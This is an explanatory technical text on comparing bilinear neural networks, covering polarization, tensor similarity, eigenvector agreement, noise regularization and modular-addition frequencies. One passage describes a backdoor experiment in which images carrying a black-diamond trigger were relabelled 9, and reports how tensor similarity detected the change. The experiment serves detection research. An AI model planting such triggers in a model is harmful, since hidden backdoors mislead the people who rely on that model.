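
For a bilinear classifier, the input-space matrix $M_k$ contains exactly the same information as the function that gives the score for digit $k$. Polarization, an identity from algebra, shows why. For a quadratic function $f(x) = x^TMx$ with symmetric $M$,

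$$x^TMy = \tfrac12\big[f(x+y) - f(x) - f(y)\big].$$

If $x$ has only pixel $i$ switched on and $y$ has only pixel $j$, the left side is the entry $M_{ij}$. In the two-pixel example from the discussion of pull-back, the score is $2x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 + 2x_2^2$. The images $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both score 2, and $(1,1)$ scores 6, so $M_{12} = \tfrac12(6-2-2) = 1$.

For 784 pixels, one can compute $M_k$ and all its eigenvectors without the weights, using only the scores of 784 images with one bright pixel and 306,936 images with two. Two classifiers that give the same scores to every possible image therefore have the same $M_k$, and the same eigenvectors wherever the eigenvalues are distinct.

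Agreement between these eigenvectors is thus evidence that two networks compute similar functions. It says nothing further about how they compute them. Take the function $4h_1^2 + 10h_1h_2 + 4h_2^2$ from the introduction to bilinear layers. One neuron can compute it as a product,

$$(2h_1+4h_2)(2h_1+h_2),$$

or two neurons can compute it as a weighted sum of squares,

$$\tfrac92(h_1+h_2)^2 - \tfrac12(h_1-h_2)^2.$$

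The two networks have the same eigenvectors, but deleting one neuron destroys the whole function in the first and only part of it in the second. Comparing eigenvectors therefore can't show whether two networks share a mechanism, if "mechanism" means how the function is divided among neurons.

The agreement still needs an explanation, because good accuracy doesn't force two classifiers to have the same $M_k$. Each training image gives one linear equation for the entries of $M_k$, so even exact scores for all 60,000 images would leave at least 247,720 of the 307,720 independent entries undetermined. Something else must determine the rest, and the obvious candidates are the classifier's width, the random initialization, the optimizer, weight decay and noise.

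### Tensor similarity

To test whether two networks compute the same function, one can compare the functions directly. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced tensor similarity for this purpose in May 2026. It is the cosine similarity between the arrays of weights that describe the two networks' functions, after symmetrizing the arrays to remove the parts that never affect the output. They use the general form of polarization, in which symmetric arrays correspond one to one with polynomials of any degree.

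For networks with one bilinear layer, the similarity is 1 if and only if one network's outputs are a positive multiple of the other's for all inputs. This is because cosine similarity is 1 only when the two arrays are positive multiples of each other, and equal symmetric arrays mean equal functions.

Their preferred version normalizes the average product of the two networks' outputs on Gaussian inputs, which came up earlier in the discussion of weighting by the images. For one digit's matrices $A$ and $B$ and independent inputs of variance 1, it is

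$$T(A,B) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(AB) + \mathrm{tr}A\;\mathrm{tr}B}{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A^2)+(\mathrm{tr}A)^2}\;\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{tr}(B^2)+(\mathrm{tr}B)^2}}.$$

If each matrix has a single positive eigenvector and the two eigenvectors have a cosine of $c$, this simplifies to $(2c^2+1)/3$. A cosine of 0.9 gives 0.87, a cosine of 0.55 gives 0.54, and perpendicular eigenvectors still give 0.33, because both squares tend to be larger for inputs with more total brightness. Intermediate scores therefore have to be compared with a chance level here too. In real classifiers, positive and negative eigenvalues partly cancel in the traces, which should lower that chance level.

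A backdoor experiment illustrates the advantage over comparing outputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to 10 percent of the images and labelling those images 9. The classifier learned to label 96 percent of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at 85 percent in training and 81 percent in testing. To measure how sharply each score separated versions of the network saved before and after the change, they subtracted the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within them.

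| Comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all digits | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave the clearest separation, but that test requires already knowing about the diamond. Tensor similarity detected the change without any images and located it at digit 9. Two classifiers from separate runs can likewise agree on nearly every ordinary digit and still give different outputs on other images.

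The saved versions in the backdoor experiment came from one training run, so they don't show whether separate runs agree. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues came closer to testing this in another experiment, where they trained a second network from a different random start on a different subset of the images. They subtracted the second network's function before it learned the digit 9 from its function afterwards, and compared the difference with the first network. The similarity fell when the first network forgot the digit 9 and recovered when it learned the digit again. So the two runs evidently shared some of how they recognized a 9, although the published curves don't show how much.

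The method works only for networks whose outputs are polynomials of their inputs. In deeper networks of this kind, the algorithm symmetrizes each layer separately, because symmetrizing the complete function would take too much computation. It can therefore give a low score to two networks that compute the same function through different intermediate steps. For example, one network might compute $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ from the products $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$, and another from $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$. Their outputs are always equal, but working through the published algorithm by hand gives a similarity of 0. (This example is a derivation, not a published result.) The digit classifier doesn't have this problem because it has only one bilinear layer.

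### Noise as a cause of agreement

In their comparisons across runs and widths, Pearce and colleagues varied the random initialization and the width but kept the rest of the training procedure the same. Agreement between those networks could therefore come from the task or from the procedure. Telling which requires changing the procedure while keeping the task the same.

In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without noise. The classifiers were almost equally accurate, at 98.34 and 98.05 percent, but their eigenvectors looked clearly different. Without noise, the patterns were grainy and too strong near the edge of the image. Adding noise removed most of both faults, and weight decay smoothed the patterns further. Pearce and colleagues suggest that regularization helps one find interpretable weights among the many that perform equally well.

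The earlier example of two equally bright pixels shows how noise can create agreement. If both pixels have brightness $t$ in every image, any feature $(\alpha, \beta)$ with $\alpha+\beta = 1$ gives the response $t$. One run may learn $(1,0)$ and another $(0,1)$, with a cosine of 0. Now add independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each pixel. The response is still $t$ on average, but it varies with variance

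$$\sigma^2(\alpha^2+\beta^2),$$

which is smallest at $\alpha = \beta = \tfrac12$. Runs that learn to resist the noise will all move towards $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and their similarity will approach 1. The labels are the same in both cases. The noise turned a task with many equally good features into one with a single best feature.

One could defend the uniqueness claim by arguing that noise changes the training images, so the two kinds of classifier learned from different data and needn't agree. But the features then depend on which noise researchers choose. In the conference paper, Pearce and colleagues compared several kinds. Gaussian noise gave the best combination of accuracy and clear patterns. Turning random pixels black or white gave lower accuracy and less clear patterns, and noise in smooth patches did worst and didn't remove the overfitting. Rotating the training images made the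 patterns broader.

Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, had little effect on the features even at high rates, and noise added to the activations had no measurable effect. In the task with the known solution, stronger regularization removed only the weaker eigenvectors, which appeared to fit chance details of the training images. So a task may determine its most important feature under many training procedures, even if the procedure determines the rest. But the edge patterns in digit classifiers trained without noise show that this isn't guaranteed for ordinary digits.

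In deeper image networks, agreement between runs also depended on training. Some forms of regularization removed the dominant component that differed between runs and made separate runs more alike. The labels matter too, because networks trained on true labels had quite different weight eigenvectors from networks trained on random labels for the same photographs. The task can therefore contribute to agreement between networks, but it is not enough to produce it alone.

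### Different frequencies in modular addition

Networks that learn modular addition are a clearer counterexample, because researchers understand their features well. The task is to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $P-1$ and give the remainder after division by $P$. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how small transformers do this. Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training examples.

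A network represents each number as an angle on a circle. For a frequency $k$, it stores the sine and cosine of $w_ka$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. It combines the angles of $a$ and $b$ by trigonometric identities and gives each possible answer $c$ a score close to

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where the sum covers a few key frequencies and the $\alpha_k$ are positive weights. Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer, so any set of frequencies puts the correct answer on top. One frequency alone gives only a small margin. With $P = 113$ and $k = 1$, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. Several frequencies increase the margin because a wrong answer that does well at one of them usually does badly at another.

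The main network of Nanda and colleagues used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing these frequencies reduced its performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it. Together, these tests give stronger evidence that the network uses these features than truncation alone, which doesn't show what happens without them. But networks from other runs used different frequencies. The table lists five networks trained on addition modulo 109, all with test accuracy above 99.95 percent.

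| Network | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 7, 22, 25 |
| 2 | 8, 14, 29, 32, 41 |
| 3 | 13, 23, 39, 45 |
| 4 | 8, 13, 32, 41 |
| 5 | 29, 37, 38, 49 |

Seven of the ten pairs of networks share no frequency. Random choices from the 54 possible frequencies would produce an average of 3.3 matches across all ten pairs, and the table contains five. In a larger sample of 151 networks, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found key frequencies spread roughly evenly over all possible values. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) notes that the same frequency number in two runs may not represent the same learned object.

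If bilinear networks computed these scores exactly, the eigenvectors of their input-space matrices would be made of sine and cosine waves at the key frequencies. Waves of different frequencies are perpendicular, so two networks with no frequency in common would have a similarity of 0 between all their top eigenvectors and a subspace overlap of 0. Even their scores would be uncorrelated, although both networks would always give the right answer.

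### Symmetry and width as replies

When $P$ is prime, all nonzero frequencies are equivalent in modular addition. Suppose we relabel every number by multiplying it by $m$, modulo $P$. The task is still modular addition, since $ma + mb = m(a+b)$, but a wave of frequency $k$ becomes one of frequency $mk$. A suitable $m$ turns any nonzero frequency into any other, up to sign. The frequencies a network learns must therefore depend on something that breaks this symmetry, such as the random starting weights or the random selection of training examples.

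Adding relabelling to the list of permitted symmetries would not make the representation unique, because relabelling doesn't change how many frequencies a network uses, and some networks in the table use four while others use five. Training choices also change the number. For addition modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues found between five and nine key frequencies in networks trained with dropout, but only three in a network trained on 70 percent of the possible pairs.

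Digit images lack the symmetry of modular addition. Exchanging their pixels at random would destroy the strokes, so there is reason to expect training to favor some patterns over others. Modular addition has several equally good sets of features, but digit recognition may not.

Another reply is that these networks were too small to use every frequency. With 512 neurons, a network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) used all 11 frequencies available for $P = 23$. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes a network with 1,024 neurons whose frequencies were spread evenly over all possible ones in addition modulo 15. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) gives a theorem for networks with one hidden layer: to add $q$ numbers modulo $P$, a network with at least

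$$2^{2q-1}\cdot\frac{P-1}{2}$$

neurons learns every frequency. For two numbers modulo 113, that is 448 neurons. The network with five key frequencies had 512 neurons in its hidden layer, but it was a transformer, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Sufficient width may thus remove the choice of frequencies. It does not necessarily make the individual eigenvectors unique. If all frequencies have equal weight, the score is

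$$\sum_{k=1}^{(P-1)/2}\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big) = \begin{cases}(P-1)/2 & \text{if } c \text{ is correct},\\ -1/2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is a natural function, since it gives the right answer one score and all wrong answers another. But the nonzero eigenvalues of the input-space matrix all have the same absolute value, so any rotation among eigenvectors whose eigenvalues share a sign gives an equally valid set. The software could therefore return quite different eigenvectors for two networks that compute this function exactly.

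### Same algorithm, different scores and neurons

The modular-addition networks do share an algorithm. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured how much such networks can still differ. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 with the same training examples, so that only the random start differed between runs of one method. The scores of separate runs had a correlation of only 0.446, and CKA between their first hidden layers was 0.57. Changing the training method barely affected the correlation, which stayed between 0.427 and 0.467, and all the methods that generalized led to the same periodic computation. The algorithm seems fairly robust to changes in training, but comparing scores would not have revealed how much the networks share.

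Networks that learned the same algorithm still used different numbers of neurons to carry it out, depending on how they were trained. Sager and colleagues computed an effective count of the contributing neurons from the outgoing weights. With standard training, the count was about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When the researchers gave every neuron's weights a gradient of equal size, it rose to about 254, and test accuracy was 97.6 percent instead of 99.8 percent. Applying the same change to a network that had already generalized also spread the computation over nearly all neurons, and its accuracy stayed at 99.7 percent. Networks with a more even spread were more robust to random deletion of neurons.

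Conversely, different algorithms can give similar scores. Sager and colleagues checked their networks against an alternative algorithm that Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023, which multiplies each cosine by $|\cos(\pi k(a-b)/P)|$. The standard formula explains 81 percent of the variance in the alternative's scores, a correlation of 0.9. A similarity as high as the best ones between digit classifiers therefore doesn't rule out a different algorithm. Sager and colleagues could tell the two algorithms apart only because they knew that the alternative's score for the correct answer depends strongly on the difference between the two numbers.

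### Uniqueness of functions, subspaces and individual features

"The representation is unique" can mean at least three things for a bilinear classifier, and each needs its own comparison between networks.

| What is unique | What separate runs must share | Suitable evidence | Published results for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function | $M_k$, up to a positive factor | tensor similarity near 1 | none across widths |
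| The subspace | the span of the top eigenvectors | subspace overlap near 1, with a large eigengap after the last one | none |
| Individual features | each top eigenvector, up to sign | cosine similarity near 1, with clear eigengaps | about 0.9 for the top five or so at equal widths; 0.5 to 0.6 between widths 30 and 300 |

If the function is unique, then the subspaces between clear eigengaps and the individual eigenvectors with distinct eigenvalues are unique too. The converse is false, because two networks can have the same subspace but weight its directions differently, or have the same eigenvectors but opposite eigenvalues. The high similarities at equal widths therefore support the uniqueness of a few individual features under one training procedure, but without the eigenvalues they don't show that the functions are the same.

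The similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 between individual eigenvectors at different widths could arise because the networks share a subspace but their eigenvectors are different combinations of the same directions. A low subspace overlap would be evidence against this explanation, but the modular-addition networks show that networks can share an algorithm even when the overlap is 0.

Accuracy, truncation and masks aren't in the table because they test one network at a time. They can show that a feature is sufficient or influential within that network. To attribute a shared feature to the task, one would compare networks trained differently, for example with Gaussian noise, with shifted images and with neither, and check which eigenvectors or subspaces appear in all of them.
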